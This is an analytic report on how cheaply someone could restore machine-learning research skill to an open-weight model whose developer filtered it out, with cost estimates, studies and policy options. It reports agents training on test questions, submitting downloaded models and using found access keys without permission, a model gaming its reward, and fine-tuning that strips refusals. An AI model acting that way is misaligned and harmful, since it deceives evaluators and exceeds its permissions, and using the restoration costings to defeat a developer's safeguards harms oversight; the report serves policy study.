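Scores have risen quickly. In March, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. The best agent in the version that Rank and colleagues presented at the ICML conference scored 27.9. By November, the official results that Gao and colleagues list included 31.96 for Kimi K3 and 33.84 for Claude Opus 4.8. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.36, about two thirds of the way from the base models' scores to those of the official models.

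Base models often score poorly on this scale because they don't answer in the expected format. When Rank and colleagues showed base models a few worked examples instead of training them, the models scored 18.1. An agent can therefore raise the score from 7.5 to about 18 largely by teaching a model how to present its answers. The same effect appears in function calling, where Opus 4.6 raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%, which accounts for about a third of its overall gain.

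### Training on recorded work sessions

Gao and colleagues needed many practice tasks to teach open-weight models this kind of work. They searched three years of papers from seven conferences, along with an evaluation platform called InspectAI, for datasets that could serve as targets for training a model. Agents located the data, rebuilt the scoring programs and checked that they ran. Of 547 candidates, 315 became working tasks. The researchers then dropped tasks with unstable scores and those on which GPT-5-mini did not beat a small base model by at least ten percentage points, leaving the 281 tasks of RSI-Dojo.

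Stronger models, the teachers, then worked on the tasks for up to five hours at a time. The paper describes them only as frontier models weaker than GLM-5.2. They used written procedures from *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which guide an agent through planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. Many sessions were still poor, so Gao and colleagues added warnings about the most common mistakes. They compared 100 sessions without the warnings to 100 with them. The share worth keeping rose from 42% to 56%, and the number that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3.

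Before training, Gao and colleagues removed recorded sessions that showed bad habits or cheating, and those in which the small model had not measurably improved. The 324 remaining sessions were long, so they split each one wherever the agent program had condensed its history to free up space. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the resulting 1,240 trajectories for four passes. The table shows how well each model then worked as an agent. The short version of the test has 12 tasks and a five-hour limit, and its scale sets the base model at 0 and the official one at 100.

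| Agent | PostTrainBench | Short version | Tasks with at least one completed training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.72 | 0.56 | 10 of 28 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 16.46 | 15.71 | 24 of 28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08 | 5.80 | 15 of 28 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 29.95 | 53.29 | 28 of 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.21 | 44.02 | 28 of 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.80 | 52.96 | 28 of 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.52 | 56.37 | 28 of 28 |
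| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.36 | 62.92 | 28 of 28 |

The larger student gained almost 17 points, far more than the variation between runs. Its lead of about two points over GPT-5.5 is less certain, because Rank and colleagues found that repeated runs of one agent often differ by that much. GPT-5.5 also ran at medium reasoning effort, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model ran at maximum. Still, a model with 3 billion active parameters roughly matched much larger ones and probably outperformed its own teachers. This was possible because it trained only on the sessions that went well.

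The smaller student's score doubled to 16.46, but this was still below the 18.1 that base models reach with a few worked examples and no training. It completed training runs on many more tasks than before, but only 12% of its 247 runs improved on its best result so far, compared with 35% for the larger student and 21% for GPT-5.5.

The larger student's score depended heavily on how the recordings were selected. On the short version of the test, it scored 30.66 when Gao and colleagues filtered only for good habits, 26.13 when they filtered only for results, and 53.29 when they did both. More than half of the improvement from 30.66 to 53.29 came from function calling, where the score rose from 46 to 95, so the size of the effect may be partly luck. Still, it makes sense that combining the filters helped, because together they remove careless sessions that succeeded anyway and careful sessions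 that failed because the task was too hard, neither of which is a good example to imitate.

### What the recordings cost

The 324 sessions the team kept lasted at most five hours each. With one chip per session, they took up to 1,620 GPU-hours, or about $6,500 at the $4 rate used earlier. If the team kept 56% of all its sessions, it recorded about 580. Including the discarded sessions, the total would be up to 2,900 GPU-hours, or about $11,600.

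The fees for the teacher models are harder to estimate because the models are unnamed. In PostTrainBench, the fees for a full round of 28 ten-hour runs ranged from under $35 for some of OpenAI's models to about $910 for Qwen3 Max, or roughly $1 to $33 a run. At those prices, 580 sessions would cost $700 to $19,000, or perhaps half that because the sessions were shorter than PostTrainBench's runs.

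Gao and colleagues don't report how many tokens they trained on. If the average trajectory had 200,000 tokens, a generous guess, four passes would come to about a billion tokens. The simple formula gives a cost of $60 for a model with 3 billion active parameters, although it ignores most of the extra computation that long texts require. Together AI would charge about $1,050 to fine-tune a similar model.

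These items add up to the $12,000 to $31,000 given at the start. The total leaves out building the 281 tasks, failed training runs, testing, and salaries. A month's work by the paper's seven authors could easily cost more than everything else.

Training a larger student model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would cost more in computing but could use the same recordings. Several restorers can also share one set of recordings, so only the first has to pay for it. For anyone who obtains a finished set, adding this skill costs about as much as restoring knowledge.

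### Whether the gains carry over to other work

RSI-Dojo's practice tasks closely resemble the test. In both, an agent trains a small model to do well on a fixed benchmark. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not include longer research projects, and that they have not used the trained model to build its successor.

Even within the test, the student's strengths matched its training data. It did well on school mathematics, science questions and health advice, which were common among the practice tasks. The teachers rarely managed to improve a model on competition mathematics, so the filters removed most of those sessions, and the student was weak there as a result. It was also weak on creative writing, where large gains often come from training the small model on a larger one's answers. No agent did that in the recordings.

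The result may also be limited to one agent program, because the student learned from sessions that used the AutoTrainess procedures and Gao and colleagues tested it with those same procedures. In a Meta study, *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on Claude 4.5 Sonnet's sessions for 60 machine learning competitions. When they ran the 30-billion-parameter model in a different agent program, it produced valid entries for 71.0% of tasks before fine-tuning and 17.7% after. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.4% to 3.2%. Imitation can evidently teach a model the habits of one program at the expense of its ability to work in others, though a larger and more varied set of tasks might have avoided this.

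*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used much more data. GPT-5 invented research tasks around public datasets, and 555 of these worked. It then attempted each task up to 256 times, which produced about 34,000 sessions. The researchers kept 17,000 of these and used them to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On MLGym, a set of research tasks heavily focused on reinforcement learning, average scores rose by between 5.7% and 9.1%. On a second set with different code and scoring, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, although results varied widely between runs. Before fine-tuning, the models often repeated the same useless edits until they ran out of attempts, but afterwards they usually tried something else.

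These gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks, but on MLGym they are modest relative to their cost. Each GPT-5 session had its own chip. Even if each session lasted only 15 minutes, 34,000 sessions would cost $34,000 in chip time, before GPT-5's fees. Cai and colleagues also point out that the recordings teach a model to carry out and refine experiments rather than to think of new ones.

They also tried an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-32B, which could matter to a restorer who is not allowed to train on a closed model's outputs. GPT-5 had still designed and checked the tasks. The two students trained on Qwen3-32B's sessions improved by about 3%. That gain is hard to distinguish from chance, because a single student's scores ranged from 0.55 to 1.75 between runs and one pair of runs showed a decline.

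About 35% of the sessions were longer than the 32,768 tokens the students could train on. Leaving these out gave better results than cutting them short, even though it left less data. A restorer with little memory would therefore have to give up the longest sessions, which may show the most about how to recover from mistakes.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings, because the model learns from its own attempts. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, applied it to Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They used 12 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. For each competition, the model wrote a complete program in one go, and the result of running it determined the reward.

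Yang and colleagues report that the small trained model had the best score on 8 of the 12 competitions. The models it was compared with included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which each ran for a day through an agent program, and GPT-4o, which ran for 100 hours. The scores they list put the small model first on only seven competitions, because Llama scored higher on one that they seem to have counted as a win. On average, the small model beat Claude by 22%.

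The comparison favours the small model, because its reward came from the same grader that decided the final scores and Yang and colleagues took the best of 128 programs. They also trained a separate copy for each competition and did not test whether any copy had become better at the other competitions. Each copy took one to three days to train on eight A100s, which would cost $770 to $2,300 at $4 per GPU-hour. Each training run produced a good solution to one problem, but may not have produced much general skill.

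The method also depends on what the model can already do. Yang and colleagues chose their 12 competitions from a set of 75 on the condition that the untrained model could produce a valid solution at least once in 128 attempts. The reason lies in how reinforcement learning uses rewards. In the common version that Zhou and colleagues describe, a model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

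$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails and earns the same reward, every $r_i - \mu$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

This could make reinforcement learning expensive for a filtered model. A model that solves a task with probability $p$ has a $1 - (1-p)^n$ chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts. If an unfiltered model solved a task 5% of the time and a filtered one 0.1% of the time, 34% of the unfiltered model's groups of eight attempts would contain a success, compared with 0.8% of the filtered model's. The filtered model would need about 42 times as many attempts to get the same number of groups containing a success.

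Partial credit reduces the problem. Yang and colleagues gave failed programs a reward of −10, plus 0.1 for each stage they completed, such as loading the data or training the model, so a program that crashed at the last step scored higher than one that crashed at the first. One training run on photographs of diseased plants still never produced a valid solution, but they saw this failure more often without partial credit. Models can also learn the wrong thing from rewards. In a competition to find the words that convey the mood of a tweet, the model learned to write programs that searched the test text for phrases instead of using machine learning.

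Another problem is the time it takes to run each attempt. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, programs for ordinary competitions took an average of 196 seconds to run. They turned their 60 competitions into 848 artificial ones with only 50 to 200 data points each, which cut the average to 14 seconds. They then tested the trained models on 22 real competitions that were not used in training, where medals depend on how an entry ranks against human competitors. Training raised the number of competitions in which Qwen3-30B-A3B won a medal from 3 to 6, and Qwen3-8B from 3 to 5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet won medals in 7.

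These gains carried over to other agent programs better than the gains from imitation did. In one program, the 30-billion-parameter model produced valid entries for 83.9% of tasks, compared with 17.7% for its imitation-trained version. But the gains did not appear in every program, and in another the same model still won only 3 medals in the 22 competitions. Each medal changes the medal rate by 4.5 percentage points, so small differences in that rate mean little.

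Combining fine-tuning on recorded sessions with reinforcement learning helped the smaller models. Reinforcement learning alone slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's share of valid entries, from 68.2% to 63.6%. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Claude's sessions first, the share after reinforcement learning was 90.9%, but the number of medals was the same. Someone restoring a filtered model could use the same order, training it first on papers to supply facts, then on recordings until it sometimes succeeds, and then with reinforcement learning.

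The last stage doesn't have to be very expensive. *AceGRPO* (2026) describes training Qwen3-30B-A3B on 134 competitions for two days on 16 H200s. That is 768 GPU-hours, or about $3,800 at $5 an hour. The model produced 25,600 responses in that time, so each took less than two minutes of GPU time on average, including training. Short tasks keep the cost down, but they leave out most of what makes research hard, such as deciding whether an experiment is worth a day of computing.

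### What changes for a filtered model

None of these students had lost its knowledge of machine learning, so the results may not fully carry over to a filtered model. The larger RSI-Dojo student learned to usually train all of a model's parameters rather than use LoRA, and to set the marker that tells the model when to stop writing. It also learned to choose suitable mathematics datasets by name, study the questions its model got wrong, and lower the learning rate in later rounds. A filtered model could copy these choices from the recordings and would learn some of the missing facts along the way. It would have more trouble when a task called for a method that no recording showed. Even the unfiltered student did badly in such cases, though it presumably knew about one such method, training on a larger model's answers.

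Much of the gain, however, came from more ordinary improvements. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed no training runs on 13 of the 28 tasks, often because its scripts did not work or it had set up the training incorrectly. Afterwards it completed at least one on every task. Writing scripts that run is mostly a programming skill, and a filtered model would have kept its programming knowledge, so it could probably learn this part from the same recordings.

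*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach an agent to speed up the training of a small language model. One of the agent's edits changed Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. The agent rewrote a slow matrix calculation inside Muon as a faster routine for the chip and made the learning rate start low and rise gradually. Muon was already in the code, so the agent did not have to recall it. The faster routine required knowledge of chips and linear algebra, which a filter might well leave in, while the change to the learning rate is standard machine learning practice.

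The amount of skill to restore also depends on the standard for recovery. Under the definition used here, a filtered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would only have to match its unfiltered twin's original score of 13.08. An agent's PostTrainBench score can't fall below the base models' score of about 7.5, so filtering could lower the twin's score by at most 5.6 points, a third of what the recordings added to the unfiltered model. After the same fine-tuning, a filtered model might therefore pass its twin's original score, even if it remained well behind a twin that had also trained on the recordings. Passing the original score may be enough for a restorer who wants a useful research agent.

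Training a filtered model and its unfiltered twin on the same recordings, then comparing them, would settle this. In the protein study, which made a similar comparison for knowledge, the filtered model stayed behind. The size of the remaining gap in research skill is unknown. The $12,000 to $31,000 is best read as only part of the total cost, since a restorer would also have to pay for papers and perhaps for extra practice.

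### Agents that run the fine-tuning

In these experiments the models are the ones being trained, but the same kind of agent can also do the fine-tuning that restores a withheld ability. PostTrainBench tests agents on almost exactly this task, and a single attempt costs at most about $63 in chip time and fees. The person directing the agent needs to be able to describe the goal, but doesn't need to know how to write a training program.

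Agents do best when the goal is narrow and easy to score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's instruction-tuned version. The agent had to improve only one ability, while Google wanted a model that was good at many things, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent is a better engineer than Google's team. But someone restoring a withheld ability also has only one to improve, and may accept some damage to the others.

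*TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises the work further by dividing it between two agents. One reads papers, looks for datasets and plans experiments, and the other writes the code and runs it on a cluster. In each round, the system tries several versions of a plan. It treats the rounds as branches of a tree and returns to the most promising ones while still trying some new ideas. Ma and colleagues gave it ten tasks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and up to 20 rounds per task.

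The small model improved on all ten tasks, but by very different amounts. The table shows four of the tasks. The last column gives the gain as a share of the original gap between the small model and a reference model with 235 billion parameters, when Gemini 3 Pro did the planning.

| Task | Before | After | Reference model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and editing molecules | 0.182 | 0.681 | 0.642 | 108% |
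| Questions about finance | 0.494 | 0.699 | 0.833 | 60% |
| Questions about Chinese law | 0.242 | 0.409 | 0.512 | 62% |
| Questions about computer science | 0.532 | 0.581 | 0.853 | 15% |

The computer science result is the most relevant to restoring machine learning knowledge, and it is the smallest share of the ten. The test covers 26 subfields, and the agents had to assemble their own training data for it. A model of this size may not have room for much more knowledge, and a filtered model with large gaps might gain more from the same effort. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an agent can restore a broad technical subject as easily as it can teach a model to edit molecules.

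Most of the experiments did not improve on their starting points. With Gemini planning, the agents made 200 attempts, of which 173 ran successfully and 38 produced an improvement. With an open-weight planner, Qwen3-Next-80B, 147 ran successfully and 17 produced an improvement. The final scores were still fairly close on several tasks, and the open-weight planner did slightly better on Chinese law. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote and ran the code in both cases, so these results do not show that an open-weight model could run the whole process.

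Agents also need supervision. Rank and colleagues caught some of them training on the test questions, submitting an instruction-tuned model they had downloaded, and generating data without permission using access keys they had found. A hobbyist who relied on an agent to restore a model might get a different model, or one that had memorised the test, and would need some expertise to notice.

Scale is another obstacle. These agents only trained models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and each model in PostTrainBench fit on one chip. Mistakes would cost far more with a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the agent would only have to choose the data and settings if a service handled the hardware.

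For research skill in particular, the agent also needs a quick way to measure progress. A function-calling test takes minutes, so an agent can try many recipes in ten hours. Scoring a model on PostTrainBench takes up to 280 GPU-hours, and even the short version takes up to 60. For faster feedback, the agent would have to use exam questions or loss on papers. Both can improve while research ability stays the same, so someone restoring that ability would still have to run some full tests to find out whether they had succeeded.

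## What training material is publicly available

A third party could collect most of the machine learning literature from one website. At the rates used earlier, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro once on all of it would cost less than $10,000. Records of research in progress are much scarcer, and the leading laboratories don't publish everything they know.

### The size and price of the literature

Most machine learning papers are on arXiv. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) counts 403,247 submissions in the artificial intelligence, machine learning and language processing categories from January 2015 to April 2026. *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of roughly 500,000 papers from January 2016 to July 2026, which also covers computer vision and a few smaller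 categories. This collection is about a sixth of arXiv, which had 2.98 million submissions in all fields by March 2026 (*Monthly Submissions*, 2026).

At 10,000 tokens each, 500,000 papers come to 5 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, supports that average. The developers gathered 101 million academic PDFs containing 972 billion tokens, or about 9,600 each. *Africa-Papers* (2026) gives a higher mean of 17,214 tokens for a sample of 100 papers, which would make the total 8.6 billion. That mean is probably too high for machine learning papers. The sampled papers averaged more than two tokens per word, perhaps because the collection includes many papers in French, Arabic and other languages that take more tokens than English.

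For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one pass over 5 to 8.6 billion tokens would take about 1,200 to 2,100 GPU-hours and cost $4,900 to $8,400. The Olmo developers' measurements suggest that the formula behind these prices is sound, at least for dense models. Their 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, or 142 GPU-hours per billion tokens, while the formula gives 159. For a sparse model, the real cost could be much higher. At the 11.67% utilisation the Shenzhen team started with, the same pass would cost $14,000 to $24,000. At Together AI's retail price for Kimi K2.6, it would cost $75,000 to $129,000.

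A restorer may not need every paper, because many apply machine learning to other fields and would add little to a model's ability to build AI systems. Someone interested mainly in language models could start with the ACL Anthology, an open archive of language-processing research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) extracted the full text of 74,029 papers published there since 2018. At 10,000 tokens each, one pass over them would cost about $720.

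arXiv does not have everything. It holds about 80% of the papers from 2022 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three of the main machine learning conferences, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026). A restorer could get many of the others from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions.

Adding new papers also costs little. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026) counts 6,008 submissions in artificial intelligence, 5,730 in machine learning and 2,880 in language processing for September 2026. Some papers appear in more than one category, so the total is at most about 14,600. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a month of these papers would cost about $140. But the quality of new papers may be falling. In October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

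Turning the papers into clean text takes more effort than downloading them. *ArXiv-to-Model* (Gupta, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes the work. Most authors upload the source files from which they typeset their papers, but many papers are split across several files or use the author's own commands, and some archives are damaged. Gupta found that the amount of usable text depended more on the choice of cleaning steps than on the amount of raw material. Gupta produced an 80-gigabyte corpus of mathematics, physics and computer science and used it to train a small model on two A100 GPUs.

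A restorer could also start from a ready-made dataset. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists an arXiv dataset with 20.8 billion tokens from all the sciences, although it would lack the most recent papers.

### Code, textbooks and records of training

Public code is far more plentiful than papers. The data for Olmo 3 include 137 billion tokens of code from GitHub. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of eight terabytes of openly licensed text. Besides code, the collection contains bug reports and discussions of proposed changes, which may matter more than papers for research skill.

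The same collection draws on catalogues of more than 94,000 open-access books, 8,000 more books on a publishing platform and 3,000 textbooks. It also includes transcripts of 1.1 million videos, with more than 470,000 hours of speech. This material covers all subjects, and probably only a small part of it concerns machine learning. But a restorer who ignored licences could also use other textbooks, course notes and recorded lectures.

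Detailed accounts of training runs are rarer. The Olmo 3 developers publish their settings and describe what worked and what went wrong. To choose a learning rate for one stage of fine-tuning, they ran four candidates in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 GPUs. The test took nearly 37,000 GPU-hours, or about $147,000 at $4 an hour, and readers can see the result for free. The developers also report losing at least a day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to unstable hardware. Gupta's paper covers 24 runs, including early ones that crashed or failed to converge.

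Some records of AI agents doing research are public too. Gao and colleagues have put data from RSI-Dojo online, and they say the PostTrainBench website publishes traces of agents' attempts at its tasks. Someone restoring the withheld ability could train a model on those traces, but PostTrainBench would then be a poor test of that model, because its training data would include attempts at the same tasks.

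### What outsiders can collect, generate or never obtain

Public papers, textbooks and code remain available after a developer filters them out of a model's training data. Someone restoring the withheld ability therefore pays only to download and clean this material and to train the model on it.

Records of research sessions often don't exist until somebody pays to have a stronger model produce them. The RSI-Dojo recordings probably cost $11,000 or more in chip time and fees. The supply depends on access to a capable teacher model. A company could refuse to let customers use its closed model this way, but it couldn't stop people from using an open-weight one. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did slightly better on PostTrainBench than the best student trained on the RSI-Dojo recordings. Whether its sessions would make equally good training data is untested.

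Private laboratory material includes internal results, unpublished methods and most failed experiments. Outsiders cannot restore this knowledge to a model because they never had it. Gupta notes that most publicly reported language models rely on proprietary data or undisclosed methods of preparing it. Papers tend to report what worked, so a model trained only on them may suggest experiments that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned.

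Recovery as defined here does not necessarily require private material. The unfiltered version of an open-weight model would normally have learned about machine learning from public text, so public text is enough to match it. Private material matters more if the standard is the best research model inside a leading laboratory, because fine-tuning on published papers would not supply methods that the laboratory has kept secret.

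Olmo 3, whose training data and methods are published, gives a rough idea of what open development can achieve. Its 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9 on a set of mathematics tests and 39.7 on a set of programming tests. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model whose training data are not public, scored 64.7 and 48.3. The gap in programming is considerable, but it may not be due to the undisclosed data, since the models also differ in training methods and amount of computing.

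### Whether controls on data could work

In biology, some researchers hope to make filtering more durable by controlling the data needed to reverse it. The collection of 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning is available only to people who register. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to protein models or to the data for training them on dangerous tasks. Their models did not readily learn about one virus family from the others, which they find encouraging for data controls.

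Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels of control for biological data. The lowest covers the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. At the two highest levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data. Staff or software would check the results before they left, and nobody could export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights would be less worrying if such controls kept the necessary data away from people who wanted to fine-tune it.

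Their proposal covers only newly created data, which is the main obstacle to adopting it for machine learning. By Gupta's rule of thumb, a billion tokens take up three to four gigabytes, so the text of 500,000 papers would occupy about 15 to 35 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Universities, companies and individuals around the world already have copies of the papers, and nobody could recall them all.

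Controls on new machine learning papers would face different problems. A method such as LoRA can be explained in a paragraph and tested on a rented chip, whereas a dataset on a virus may contain thousands of measurements from expensive laboratory work that a summary cannot replace. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict only a narrow subset of biological data, and say that even this would work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological research adopted similar rules. A control on machine learning papers would have to cover thousands of new papers a month, most of them harmless.

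Even if governments managed to keep new AI research methods from being published, the effect would be slow, because the existing literature already explains how to design, pretrain and fine-tune large models. A model with restored research ability would fall behind as unpublished methods accumulated, but nobody knows how quickly it would become useless for research.

Controls might work better for recorded research sessions and detailed training logs. Like laboratory measurements, they cost money to produce, few groups have them, and a short summary loses much of their value. Keeping new recordings private could make it more expensive for a hobbyist to restore the withheld ability. It would do less against a funded start-up, which could record its own sessions for a few tens of thousands of dollars.

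### How the width of the filter changes the job

A filter that removed only arXiv's machine learning papers would take out 5 to 8.6 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. The model would keep the mathematics, programming and statistics that research ability depends on, so someone restoring that ability would only have to train it on the missing papers.

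The model would also pick up some machine learning from the documents that remained. Rathi and Radford describe an early example with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of these contained short passages of French, and GPT-2 learned enough from them to produce basic French when prompted. A model could similarly learn a good deal about neural networks from software manuals, news articles and forum discussions.

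A wide filter would leave more to restore. If it removed most code along with the papers, a restorer might have to train on something like the 137 billion tokens gathered for Olmo 3. One pass over them would cost about $133,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least 15 times as much as a pass over the papers. The strict biology filter removed about 8% of documents. If a filter removed 8% of all the tokens in the corpus, restoring them all would cost about $2.6 million. That is an upper estimate, because a restorer could skip material like the documents that the milder biology filter's classifier cleared, which were nearly half of those it rechecked.

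This protection makes the developer's model less useful. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much filtering out medical documents harmed performance in biology. They compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data by their loss on the correct answers to test questions.

| Parameters | Change in loss on medicine (nats) | On biology | On general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
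| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

The loss on biology rose between a quarter and a third as much as the loss on medicine, while the loss on general subjects hardly changed. Filtering individual tokens raised the loss on medicine more, by 2.39 to 3.04 nats, but it also raised the loss on biology by 0.61 to 1.01 nats, again about a quarter to a third as much.

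Rathi and Radford found no noticeable harm to their largest models' performance on multiple-choice biology tests. The two results are compatible because a model can become less confident in a right answer and still rank it above the wrong ones. They also trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Their token filter could reach the same medical loss as the document filter with less damage to biology, so a developer can reduce the harm by choosing more precisely what to remove.

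Precision may be harder to achieve in machine learning, because its researchers use the same programming languages and much of the same statistics as other engineers and scientists. If a model's programming ability fell even a quarter as much as its machine learning ability, customers would probably notice.

In their milder filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of the removed documents with others that contained suspicious keywords but that a classifier had judged harmless, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. A developer could likewise replace machine learning papers with ordinary statistics and software documents. This might protect the abilities that customers pay for, but it would also preserve more of the foundation that a restorer needs.

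## Whether open weights make withholding pointless

The argument that filtering an open-weight model is pointless has four premises:

1. Restoring the missing ability is cheap.
2. The training material is public.
3. Someone will restore the ability and share the result.
4. Unfiltered open-weight models of similar strength exist anyway.

If all of these are true, a developer who filters out machine learning research makes its own model worse without withholding anything. The argument is strong against one developer filtering alone, mainly because people can already download unfiltered models that do well on tests of AI research. It is weaker for research skill than for facts, and it leaves out everyone who would use the model as published.

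### Whether skill is as cheap to restore as facts

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, largely accept the premise about cost. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make harmful fine-tuning laborious. They add that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they are unsure how much of an obstacle the training data would be. The prices calculated earlier support them on knowledge of machine learning, since one efficient pass over the field's whole literature would cost less than $10,000 in computing, even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

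Restoring a skill through fine-tuning may cost more. OpenAI produced some of the best evidence when it tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train such an LLM from scratch. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material, especially in biology, and had halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets.

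The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and to find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory procedures. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and only one point above it on the fourth. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models were about level on average.

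Training in cybersecurity improved the model much less. It practised on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it on a stronger model's successful sessions, much as Gao and colleagues did in RSI-Dojo, and saw no improvement. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. The model had already trained extensively as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that more practice at hacking made little difference.

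These results suggest that skill can be hard to add, but they don't show how hard it is to undo a filter. The researchers never trained the model on the documents that OpenAI had removed, and they say that doing so might have raised its scores further. There may also have been little to restore, since gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same filter.

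Wallace and colleagues did not test AI self-improvement, although OpenAI tracks it as a serious risk. They thought that gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. The RSI-Dojo results weaken this assumption, because Gao and colleagues more than doubled an open-weight model's PostTrainBench score for at most about $31,000 in computing and fees.

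The two results may differ because the tasks differ. The RSI-Dojo recordings taught a procedure for tuning small models that worked on most of the test, while hacking challenges vary more, so copying the solution to one helps less with the next. Open-ended AI research probably has more in common with the hacking challenges. If so, someone fine-tuning a filtered model could cheaply teach it routine research work but might have to spend much more to teach it to choose and pursue new ideas.

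### Whether the price would stop casual users

A cost that a start-up would hardly notice may still deter a hobbyist. One training pass over the machine learning literature would cost at least $75,000 at Together AI's retail price for Kimi K2.6. But a hobbyist could choose a smaller model. For one with 3 billion active parameters, like the better RSI-Dojo student, the formula gives $300 to $510 for the same pass, and Together AI would charge about $5,300 to $9,000. The hobbyist would also have to clean the papers, find training settings that work and test the result, which most people wouldn't bother to do.

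People who want the withheld ability may not have to restore it themselves, because one person can do so and share the modified weights with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A developer can't recall those copies or the originals. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

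Removing refusals is much easier than restoring knowledge of a whole subject, so these models don't prove that anyone would pay for the harder job. But a model with restored research ability would be easier to share than one trained to help with weapons. Many companies have legitimate reasons to want a model that can train other models, and websites that host open-weight models would have no obvious reason to remove such a model. If a start-up spent $50,000 on the work and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be $5 per download.

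A start-up that restored the ability might prefer to keep its model private and sell access. But university groups often publish their results, and one good public version would remove the cost barrier for casual users. The high cost of fine-tuning therefore protects against hobbyists only for a time. It is hard to estimate how long, because no developer appears to have released a leading open-weight model without machine learning research in its training data.

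### Supplying the missing papers without training

The premise about public data is true of papers and code, but much less true of recorded research sessions. A user may not even need to fine-tune on papers, because a filtered model can use facts in its prompt.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of the biology filtering study, has become more worried about this. The study assumed that a model adds little for people who can search for themselves. By autumn 2026, O'Brien considered that assumption a mistake, based too much on the chatbots of 2025. O'Brien can write code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock.

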